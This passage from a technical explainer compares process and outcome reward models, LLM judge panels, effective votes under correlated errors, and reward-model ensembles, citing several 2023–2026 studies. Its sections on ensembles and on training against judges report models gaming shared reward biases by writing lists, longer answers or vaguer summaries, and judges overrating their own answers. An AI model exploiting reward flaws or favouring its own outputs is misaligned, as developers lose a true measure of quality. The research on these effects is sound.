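The forty-paragraph bus report would fail more often than not even if it contained no errors. Cutting the text into smaller pieces makes this worse. A sound chain of 150 pieces, which splitting at blank lines can produce, would pass only 5% of the time. To pass 80% of sound 100-step chains, the evaluator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per step.

Real false alarms are probably not independent, which makes the result less severe. If they come in runs of five, a sound 100-step chain has fewer separate chances to fail and passes about 67% of the time. Long chains still pass less often than short ones. With independent false alarms, a sound 10-step solution is nearly twice as likely to pass as a sound 40-step one, so the evaluator favours short solutions. Adding a step to check the answer also lowers a solution's chance of passing, because the evaluator might flag that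 step.

The mean avoids this problem but hides real errors. If a 100-step chain has one fatal step at 0.2 and the rest at 0.99, its mean is 0.982. That is higher than the mean of a sound chain whose steps all score 0.98.

### Step scores outside mathematics

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether the advantage of step scores in mathematics carries over to other fields. They trained four types of evaluator:

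- A classifier ORM reads the whole chain and gives one probability that the answer is correct.
- A classifier PRM gives each step a probability, and the lowest one becomes the chain score.
- A generative ORM writes out a check of the chain and ends with one yes or no.
- A generative PRM writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first one it considers wrong, and says yes only if every step passes.

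For the two generative evaluators, the chain score is the probability of "yes", averaged over 10 or 16 written checks.

In mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, the results matched earlier work. The classifier PRM chose better solutions than the classifier ORM. The generative evaluators did better than both, and the generative ORM did best by a small margin. The smaller classifier ORM did worse than a simple majority vote.

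For other fields, they used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law, health, history, engineering and mathematics. The training data came from *VersaPRM* (2025), and its steps had been labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when each evaluator chose among solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

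| Way of choosing | From 4 solutions | From 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 54.2 | 57.2 |
| Classifier ORM | 61.5 | 65.4 |
| Classifier PRM | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Generative ORM | 63.9 | 70.0 |
| Generative PRM | 59.1 | 64.3 |
| A perfect choice | 71.6 | 86.1 |

The classifier PRM lost its lead over the classifier ORM, and the generative PRM went from nearly the best of the four to the worst. The overall pattern held for solutions from five models and for evaluators built on other base models. The generative ORM also did best on a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal questions, it beat the generative PRM on one model's solutions and matched it on another's.

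The most successful evaluator, the generative ORM, still examines the steps, since it is prompted to check the solution "step by step". This result is therefore no reason for an evaluator to ignore them. The generative ORM just doesn't have to use a fixed rule to combine the steps into a verdict. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, both kinds of ORM became much less accurate, which shows that they were not judging by the final answer alone. The written checks are much slower, though, taking the generative ORM about 0.057 seconds per solution, compared with 0.0005 for the classifiers.

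### Chains that recover from an error

Lee and colleagues give two explanations for the PRMs' poor results. The first is that a PRM cannot reward a chain that makes a mistake and then corrects it. They trained the PRMs on each chain only up to the first wrong step, assuming that every later step was also wrong. On ProcessBench, 15.3% of the chains contained a wrong step but reached the correct answer. The PRMs did particularly badly on these chains. Larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones, while larger ORMs did better.

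Two details make this result harder to interpret. The 15.3% must include any chains that reached the correct answer by luck, such as the pencil solution whose two errors cancel. The test counts a PRM as mistaken if it rejects that solution, although a developer who wants sound reasoning would call the rejection right. Also, in the mathematics experiments, Lee and colleagues trained the ORMs to reject any solution with an incorrect step, even if the solution later recovered from the error. The training assumption therefore can't fully explain why the ORMs handled these chains better.

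Recovery also tends to make chains longer. Lee and colleagues sorted the MMLU-Pro chains into groups by length, from one or two steps up to 162, and found that the PRMs fell behind the ORMs as chains got longer. They then compared the average number of steps in each of the 14 fields with each evaluator's gain over majority voting:

| Evaluator | Correlation between length and gain |
|---|---|
| Classifier ORM | 0.316 |
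| Classifier PRM | −0.058 |
| Generative ORM | 0.399 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 |

With only 14 fields, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.53 to pass the usual test of significance, and only the generative PRM's does. The generative PRM is also the evaluator that rejects a chain after a single failed step, as in the false-alarm calculation above. The classifier PRM, which takes the minimum step score, shows almost no correlation. The fields differ in more than length, so we can't conclude from the correlation that length is the cause.

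### Noisy labels and missing long chains

The second explanation concerns the training data, since automatic step labels contain mistakes. To see how much this matters, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of PRM800K's human labels. The classifier PRM became much less accurate at judging solutions to grade-school problems. The generative PRM lost less accuracy, so random label noise alone probably doesn't explain why it fails in other fields.

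They point instead to how they built the generative PRM's training set. A larger model wrote the example checks, which were kept for the generative ORM if their one verdict agreed with the label, but for the PRM only if every verdict up to the first error agreed. As with false alarms, the chance of a disagreement grows with each step, so if the larger model agrees with 90% of the labels, only 35% of the checks of sound ten-step chains are kept. In practice, 51% of checks were kept for the ORM and 28% for the PRM, and only 13.5% in engineering, where the filter changed the distribution of chain lengths most. The PRM was therefore trained on too few long chains. Across the 14 fields, its gain over majority voting was smaller where the filter changed the distribution more, with a correlation of −0.625.

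But a direct test gave this explanation little support. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the checks and reduced the measured distortion in length by about a third, yet accuracy with 16 solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. Having another model relabel many of the steps helped about as little. Some of the distortion remained in both cases, so these results don't rule the explanation out.

All four evaluators also learned by imitating examples or fitting labels. Results from Fan and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues suggest that evaluators that write out their reasoning can gain a great deal from reinforcement learning, so this comparison may understate what a generative PRM can do.

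### What the proofs assume

Lee and colleagues also prove that a PRM's error grows with the length of the chain while an ORM's does not. They define the error as the logarithm of the evaluator's chain score minus the logarithm of the true probability that the chain is correct. For a chain of T steps, the theorems say:

average squared error of an ORM ≤ a constant

average squared error of a PRM ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

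Here σ² is a lower limit on the average variance of the error per step, k is the maximum number of steps between two related errors, and ρ limits how far related errors can cancel. In the proof, the chain score is the product of the step scores, so its logarithm is a sum and the errors in the logarithms add up. Unless they mostly cancel, the variance of the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. If σ is 0.05 and no errors cancel, the typical error is at least 0.16 for 10 steps (a factor of about 1.17 in the chain score) and 0.5 for 100 steps (a factor of about 1.65). The limit is higher for a generative PRM because its written checks vary from one sample to the next.

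The bound for ORMs follows almost directly from what the proof assumes. It assumes that the variance of an ORM's error has a limit that doesn't depend on chain length, and that the systematic part of the error is constant. Only experiments can show whether a model can judge a 100-step chain as well as a 10-step one.

The proofs also assume that if the final step is correct, every earlier step was correct too. But 15.3% of the ProcessBench chains reached the right answer despite an earlier error.

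The variance term is also a problem for classifiers. It measures how much the error varies for a given chain, but a trained classifier always gives the same chain the same scores. The variance could come from training the classifier several times, but then the theorem describes differences between training runs and does not guarantee that the error of any one classifier grows.

Finally, the proofs multiply the step scores, but the classifier PRM in the experiments used their minimum. The generative PRM doesn't multiply step scores either, because its chain score comes from the final yes or no. If every step's log-score is off by at most 0.05, the logarithm of the minimum is also off by at most 0.05, however long the chain is, while the logarithm of the product can be off by 5 for a chain of 100 steps. But the minimum ignores accumulated risk, so it can overestimate the probability that the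 whole chain is correct. It gives chain B 0.95 when that probability may be 0.60.

The mismatch seems to matter little in practice. Lee and colleagues report only marginal differences between the minimum, mean, product and last score. With 16 solutions from one small model, the minimum gave 60.3% and the product 60.1%. One might expect a larger gap if the product's errors grew so much faster than the minimum's. The case against PRMs outside mathematics therefore rests more on the measured results than on the theorems.

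Those results cover only questions with checkable answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in the first version of the paper that the results may not carry over to open-ended writing, such as the bus report.

### Scoring a step in light of the whole chain

A different response to these problems is to change what the evaluator sees before it scores a step. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, give their evaluator the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and all the later steps. The evaluator then writes an analysis of four points:

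- whether the step agrees with what came before
- whether the later steps bear it out
- whether it is valid in itself
- whether it still serves the question

It ends with "correct" or "incorrect", and this verdict is included in the input for the next step. Because the evaluator reads ahead, its score is not a next-step score as we have used the term so far.

An exploratory step can look like a mistake until the later steps are known. Without those steps, the evaluator found the first error in 49.2% of cases, flagged the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in the rest. With them, it flagged the wrong step in 15.7% of cases, a drop that Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to the evaluator no longer penalising detours.

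Before reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.3 on ProcessBench, and removing parts of its input had these effects:

| Input | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| Without earlier verdicts | 61.1 | 69.8 |
| Without later steps | 56.3 | 71.6 |
| Without either | 57.0 | 66.2 |

On ProcessBench, the earlier verdicts help only when the later steps are also visible. Removing the later steps lowers the score by 16 points there but by only 1.3 on PRMBench. After reinforcement learning, the small version scored 74.3 on ProcessBench and a 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8. Both scores are well below the 85.2 that Fan and colleagues got from a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on verdicts about whole solutions.

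It is also unclear how well GPRM handles solutions that make an error and then correct it. PRM800K's solutions stop at the first error, so Zhang and colleagues had a larger model continue them for the reinforcement learning stage and kept only continuations that ended in a wrong answer. This stage therefore included no wrong step that the solver later repaired. On ProcessBench, an evaluator should report "60 − 18 = 48" as an error even if the solution then says "No, that should be 42". Someone choosing a solution would still want to accept this chain, and whether it is accepted depends on how the step scores are combined.

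For general questions, Zhang and colleagues use the share of steps that GPRM judges correct, which is the mean of yes-or-no scores. In a long chain, one wrong step lowers this score only slightly, whether or not a later step repairs the error. A bus report with a false price in one of its forty paragraphs would score 0.975 even if the whole recommendation depended on that price.

Letting the evaluator see later steps when it scored a step modestly improved the choice among finished solutions. When picking one of eight solutions on six mathematics tests, average accuracy was 50.0% with the later steps and 47.8% without them, compared with 48.0% for a majority vote. Including the later steps meant the evaluator processed 16% more tokens. The gain was larger when GPRM guided a solution as the model wrote it, with accuracy of 55.0% compared with 48.6%. But the model then had to complete every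 candidate step into a full solution before GPRM could score it, which raised the number of tokens by 72%.

Other methods also use later text or context. BiPRM, the evaluator in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, adds a second pass that scores the steps from last to first. In one configuration on a set of competition problems, accuracy with an ordinary PRM fell from 21.2% to 17.2% as the number of candidate solutions rose from 8 to 128, presumably because a larger set is more likely to contain a bad solution that the PRM overrates. With BiPRM, accuracy fell less, from 24.2% to 22.4%. BiRM, described in Zheng and colleagues' survey, scores both the correctness of the steps so far and the chance of future success.

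*ContextPRM* (2025) trains its evaluator to judge whether each step is coherent with its context instead of whether it is correct in isolation. The paper reports consistent gains in non-mathematical fields, where earlier PRMs had struggled. Coherence transfers between fields more easily than factual knowledge, but it is a weaker standard because a step can be coherent with an earlier error. For example, "48 ÷ 6 = 8" is coherent with the false line "60 − 18 = 48" before it.

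None of this directly answers Lee and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare GPRM with a generative ORM trained on the same data. The closest evidence is a test in which evaluators choose the better of two answers to a question. On MMLU-Pro questions, the 4-billion-parameter GPRM chose correctly 67% of the time. Athene-RM-8B, a reward model twice its size that gives one score to a whole answer, was correct 68% of the time, and its 70-billion-parameter version was correct 77% of the time.

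## How much do several evaluators add, and how should they be combined?

Having several evaluators score the same output can correct some of the mistakes a single evaluator makes. The classic argument comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that each voter picks the correct option with probability p and that voters make mistakes independently. If p is above 1/2, a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. Three judges that are each right 70% of the time have a 78% chance of a correct majority, and nine have a 90% chance. If p is below 1/2, adding voters makes the group less likely to be right. Nine judges that are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 27% of the time.

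Independence is the premise that causes trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes rival theorems in which some small group size is best, or in which even a huge group can be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Language models may be a good example, since they become competent by training on much of the same text, from which they can also learn the same mistakes.

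### The effective number of votes

Suppose k evaluators score an output and a developer averages their scores. Each evaluator's error has variance σ², and r is the average correlation between two evaluators' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, so there are k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by k² gives

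variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

With n independent evaluators, this variance would be σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, n approaches 1 ÷ r and never exceeds it.

| Average correlation r | 3 evaluators | 9 evaluators | 32 evaluators | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 32 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 7.80 | 10 |
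| 0.391 | 1.68 | 2.18 | 2.44 | 2.56 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.43 |

The formula describes noise in an average, so it is only a guide to how often a majority vote will be right. It also doesn't account for any error that is the same for every output. If all the judges score every report one point too low, that error has no variance and doesn't affect r.

### Nine judges from seven families

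In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, a judge reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common label counted as correct.

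The majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, and about 67.5% for the average judge. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently, the majority vote was right 94.0% of the time.

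Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers. The table also includes three alternatives to a simple majority vote.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
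| Votes weighted to offset correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Independent judges (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. It did slightly worse than a majority vote on MNLI, and Kohli suggests that its estimates are wrong when judges are highly correlated. That makes sense, because votes alone don't show whether judges agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. The other two methods learn their weights from known answers. The last one did best of the three on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

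The comparison with the best judge somewhat understates the panel's value, because finding the best judge also requires known answers. A developer without known answers who picks one of the nine judges at random would expect 67.5% on MNLI and would do better with the panel. On SNLI, however, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, so using a few hundred labelled examples to find the best judge might help more than adding eight judges.

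Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation between two judges was 0.047 higher within a family than between families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven amounted to 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 for an average group of seven. The better judges tended to fail on the same hard items, which fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's point about competence and independence. Removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate. Having the judges reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

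Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity cannot explain all of them, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

More judges do not help either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on samples from the same three inference datasets and found that the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. On MNLI and AlphaNLI, it was worth fewer than Kohli's nine judges because its errors were more correlated.

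The count depends on what the panel is for. For estimating how people's opinions divide, rather than just which label is most common, the 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people. Li and colleagues estimate that another 32 judges would add at most about 0.1 to that figure. A third measure, of how varied the judges' errors are, gave 4.2 to 6.5. This measure can rise even when the panel becomes less accurate. Li and colleagues construct a four-judge panel in which it rises by 14% while the squared error of the average rises by 25%.

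They also searched for better small panels by replacing up to two members of a panel made up of the five or seven most accurate judges. The panels they found were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their errors were 25% to 56% more varied. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. Some of the gain may be luck, because they used the same items to choose among thousands of panels and to measure their accuracy. Still, the result suggests that a weaker judge can be worth including if the strong ones make similar errors.

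### Why an earlier panel looked better

Much of the enthusiasm for panels goes back to Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They combined three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) and found that the panel agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. Kohli reconciles the two results by saying that this earlier work compared its panel with the average judge. In fact the main comparison was with GPT-4, which was not on the panel, and the results also list each member:

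| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The first three columns give chance-corrected agreement with human graders on whether an answer to a factual question matches the reference answer. The last column gives the correlation with a ranking of models based on people's votes.

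Verga's panel was about as good as its best member on the three question sets, beating it by 0.014 and 0.004 on two and losing by 0.006 on the third. Its lead was larger on Chatbot Arena. Kohli's panel was also about as good as its best judge on MNLI, but it trailed by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the other three datasets. Part of the difference may be that Verga's three judges were close in quality, so there was no outstanding judge for the other two to outvote.

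GPT-4 was a weak baseline on the first question set, where it seemed to bring in outside knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of the gap with the panel.

The panel also removed the need to choose one judge in advance. Haiku was the best member on two question sets and Command R on the third, so a developer could easily have chosen the wrong one. Verga and colleagues also found that judges tend to overrate their own answers. On one set of harder questions, each judge scored its own answers more generously than any other model's. A panel dilutes this bias because only one member has it for any given answer.

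### Rules for combining scores

Suppose three judges mark two bus reports out of 5. Report X gets 5, 5 and 2, and report Y gets 4, 4 and 3. A mark of 3 or more counts as a pass.

| Rule | Report X | Report Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Median (the middle mark) | 5 | 4 |
| Worst case (the lowest mark) | 2 | 3 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 3.00 | 3.56 |
| Majority of passes | Pass | Pass |
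| Unanimity | Fail | Pass |

X ranks above Y by the mean and the median, but below Y by the worst case and the variance penalty. Which ranking is right depends on why the third judge gave X a 2. If only that judge detected the false price in paragraph 6, the worst case and the variance penalty are right to rank X lower. If it misread the report, they rank a good report lower because of one judge's mistake.

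Requiring every judge to accept an output makes sense when accepting a bad output is much worse than rejecting a good one. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests this rule on database queries. However, false alarms accumulate as judges are added, just as they do over the steps of a chain. If each of nine judges wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs, independently of the others, only 39% of good outputs pass.

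In Kohli's data, the nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with 28% of majority votes on all items. So unanimity is informative, but far less than it would be with independent judges, whose unanimous verdicts would be wrong about 0.02% of the time. Requiring unanimity also left more than two thirds of the items without a verdict.

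When judges agree closely, the rule for combining their scores hardly matters. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three models to mark medical diagnoses and took the mean of their scores, because the median had no clear advantage. All three models were consistently stricter than panels of human experts. Averaging or voting cannot remove an error that every judge makes, but comparison with human scores can, and the study calibrated its judges on 300 human scores.

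A constant error like this would do little harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group's average removes it. Shared errors are dangerous when they favour some outputs over others, as a preference for long answers does.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers studied such errors in trained reward models before panels of prompted judges became common. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained five small reward models on its labels, using the same data for each and changing only the random seed. They then used the small models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers and checked the choice against the large one.

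Another version of the experiment used labels that were wrong a quarter of the time, to imitate disagreement among human labellers. As the number of candidates grew, answers chosen by the mean eventually got worse, but those chosen by the worst-case rule or with a variance penalty did not. One model that greatly overrates an answer can pull up the mean, while the lowest score is inflated only if every model overrates the answer. When the scores served as rewards for training, the latter two rules reduced the problem, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

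Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with real human preference data. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, so they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. They then used the models to choose the best of several candidate summaries of Reddit posts, and measured how often the chosen summary beat an ordinary one. It won 85.3% of the time with an average single model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble pretrained separately.

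The rule for combining scores made little difference in their tests. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and they found the worst-case rule inferior overall. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), however, prefers the worst case. Differences in how noisy the members are may explain the disagreement. The mean failed for Coste and colleagues when many of the training labels were wrong, and in the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, the cautious rules did slightly better for some of the smaller models, which were less accurate.

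None of these rules helps when all the members make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues trained models against the ensembles and found several changes in the outputs that every member rewarded:

- A model trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original post. The longest sequence of characters that appeared in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, doubled too.
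- A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary that says less has less to get wrong.

A later proof in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows why larger ensembles don't solve this. The proof covers a language model optimally trained on the mean score of n reward models drawn independently from the same source, such as repeated training runs. As n grows, the true quality of the language model's outputs approaches what it would be after training on the average of every reward model the source could produce. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the source has no bias, that limit is as good as training on the true reward. If its reward models all tend to overrate lists, a larger ensemble only brings the outcome closer to that of training on a reward that overrates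 lists.

Even without bias, the guarantee can be weak in practice. The proof multiplies 1 ÷ √n by a constant that can grow exponentially as the penalty for moving away from the original model gets smaller. An ensemble may therefore need very many members before the guarantee is useful for a model that has moved far from the original.

### Training against two judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested whether a panel of prompted judges makes a better reward for training. They followed the method of *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which a judge reads an answer and its rubric and gives one overall mark. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model with different judges, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt, and tested the resulting models on the 3,931 English prompts in HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

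GPT-4o-mini graded this test. It had also been one of the training judges, so Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade some of the answers.

| Training judge or judges | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | 95% interval | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | 0.246–0.267 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 | 0.286–0.307 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.299–0.320 | 0.290 |
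| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | 0.312–0.332 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.328–0.349 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.329–0.349 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 | 0.297–0.317 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 | 0.337–0.357 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 | 0.320–0.339 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 | 0.353–0.374 | 0.355 |

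With the rubrics unchanged, the score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on which single judge was used. Averaging Gemini's and DeepSeek's marks gave 0.307, well below the score with DeepSeek alone. To do better, Liu and colleagues changed both how they combined the marks and which answers the model learned from.

The first change gives more weight to the more confident judge. Like the method of Kwok and colleagues, it averages the marks from 1 to 5 by the probability that the judge gives each one. It also computes the variance around this expected mark. The judge's weight is

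weight = 1 ÷ (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge is certain that an answer deserves a 4. Its expected mark is 4, its variance is 0 and its weight is 1. Another judge is split evenly between 1 and 5. Its expected mark is 3, its variance is 4 and its weight is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. The combined mark is

(1 × 4 + 0.2 × 3) ÷ (1 + 0.2) = 4.6 ÷ 1.2 = 3.83

An unweighted average of the expected marks would be 3.5. Dividing 3.83 by 5 gives a reward of 0.77. The rule uses each judge's confidence without checking whether it is justified, so it helps only if judges tend to be less certain when they are wrong.

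The second change drops disputed answers. If two judges' marks differ by more than 30% of the scale (1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5), the answer's reward is replaced with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. Its advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from it. In the example above, the expected marks differ by 1 point, so the answer keeps its own reward.

The best combination used both changes and scored 0.364, and its interval lies above those of all the single judges. It still led DeepSeek alone by 2.3 percentage points when GLM-5.3-Flash did the grading, so GPT-4o-mini's double role doesn't explain the result. Training on marks from GPT-4o, a more expensive single judge, scored 0.335 and cost $18.42 in judge fees, compared with $4.46 for the pair.

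The evidence that combining Gemini and DeepSeek improves on a single judge is weaker. The pair's result of 0.347 is within the error bars of the best single judge, and under GLM-5.3-Flash the pair reached only 0.322, compared with 0.332 for DeepSeek alone.

The intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't account for differences between training runs, which may be large. In one comparison on 1,000 prompts, Liu and colleagues varied the threshold for dropping answers. The Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 when no answers were dropped, 0.330 at the chosen threshold, and 0.273 at a slightly looser threshold that dropped 2% of answers. Dropping so few answers seems unlikely to lower the score by about 0.04 unless training runs vary a lot.

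Another comparison replaced the confidence weight with the probability of the judge's most likely mark. In the example above, this would change the combined mark only from 3.83 to 3.67, yet the trained model's score fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's. More encouragingly, when Liu and colleagues chose the best pair's threshold on half of the HealthBench prompts, that pair scored 0.362 on the other half.

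It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from dropping disputed answers and how much from weighting by confidence. Dropping disputed answers added 4 points with Gemini and DeepSeek as judges. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain averaging with dropping scored 0.295, lower than either judge alone, and confidence weighting without dropping scored 0.330. Only the combination of dropping and confidence weighting beat both single judges. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only identified disputed answers, the score was 0.342, barely above the 0.339 for GPT-4o-mini alone.

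Dropping answers on which the evaluators disagree can discard useful scores. Liu and colleagues examined four further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model as evaluators. The rule removed a quarter of all answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher score to 99.6% of those. In one case, the rubric required a clear statement that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the answer argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave the answer 4.99 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. The lower score was correct under the rubric, but the rule dropped the answer, so the model being trained learned nothing from that score. Liu and colleagues warn that the rule could also discard answers in which only one evaluator has detected a safety problem.

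The method did not clearly help in science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, models trained with single judges scored between 0.345 and 0.406, and the model trained with the best combination scored 0.412. The test used half of the 198 questions, so the lead of 0.006 over the best single judge is about half a question per run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this lead is not significant across five training runs. They also tested one trained model per method on all 198 questions, with the answer options in ten different orders. The model trained with the best combination scored 39.3%, with an interval from 37.6% to 41.1%, and those trained with the best single judges scored 38.4%.

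### Longer answers

The judges also affected how long the model's answers became. Liu and colleagues measured this on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with answers cut off at 1,024 tokens.

| Training judge | Mean length in characters | Answers of 4,000 characters or more | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3,016 | 16.3% | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 |
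| GPT-4o-mini with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% | 0.314 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 0.317 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% | 0.208 |

Answers grew longer under each single judge in the table, and they nearly tripled under gpt-oss-120b. The model trained with that judge scored below the untrained model in this test, although it scored 0.322 in the main test, which allowed eight times as many tokens. The shorter limit probably cut off most of its answers.

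Averaging cannot remove a preference for length that all the judges share, and two judges that both overrate a long answer will not appear to disagree. A direct length penalty worked much better: it cut the average length under GPT-4o-mini by more than half, and the score went up slightly.

### Repeating one check or making different checks

In the panels so far, every member answers the same question about the same output, and the extra members are there to cancel each other's errors. Evaluators can also check different things. For the bus report, one might check whether the conclusions follow from the findings, another whether the sources support the figures, and a third whether the report has the required format.

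The effective number of votes doesn't measure the value of a group in which each evaluator checks something different. If one checks logic, another evidence and a third format, and their errors are unrelated, the formula gives three effective votes, even though only one evaluator has checked each of the three.

By this arithmetic, a panel that is already large is better used for several different checks than for one. At Kohli's average correlation of 0.391, going from three judges to nine on the same question raises the effective number of votes from 1.68 to 2.18. A developer could instead split the nine judges into groups of three to check logic, evidence and format separately. If the correlation within each group is the same, each question gets 1.68 effective votes, so the developer loses half an effective vote on one question but gains checks on two others.

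This works only if the evaluators check different things. If one model scores the output with three different prompts, a fluent style may raise all three scores. Evaluators are more certain to check different things when they use different methods. For example, code could test the format, or one judge could open the cited sources while another sees only the argument.

The two kinds of group also need different rules for combining scores. Suppose the report gets 0.9 for logic, 0.3 for evidence because of the false price, and 1.0 for format. The mean is 0.73, which lets good formatting make up for a false figure. Dropping the report as disputed would also be a mistake, because the evaluators are scoring different things and all three scores may be correct. It makes more sense to average repeated scores for the same question first, then decide how much a high score on one question can make up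 for a low score on another. For instance, a developer might cap the total score when the evidence score is low.

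## What do step scores teach a model during training?

A step score changes a model only by changing the advantage of the tokens in that step. For each token in a sampled output, the training method makes roughly this update:

change in weights = learning rate × advantage × direction that makes the token more likely

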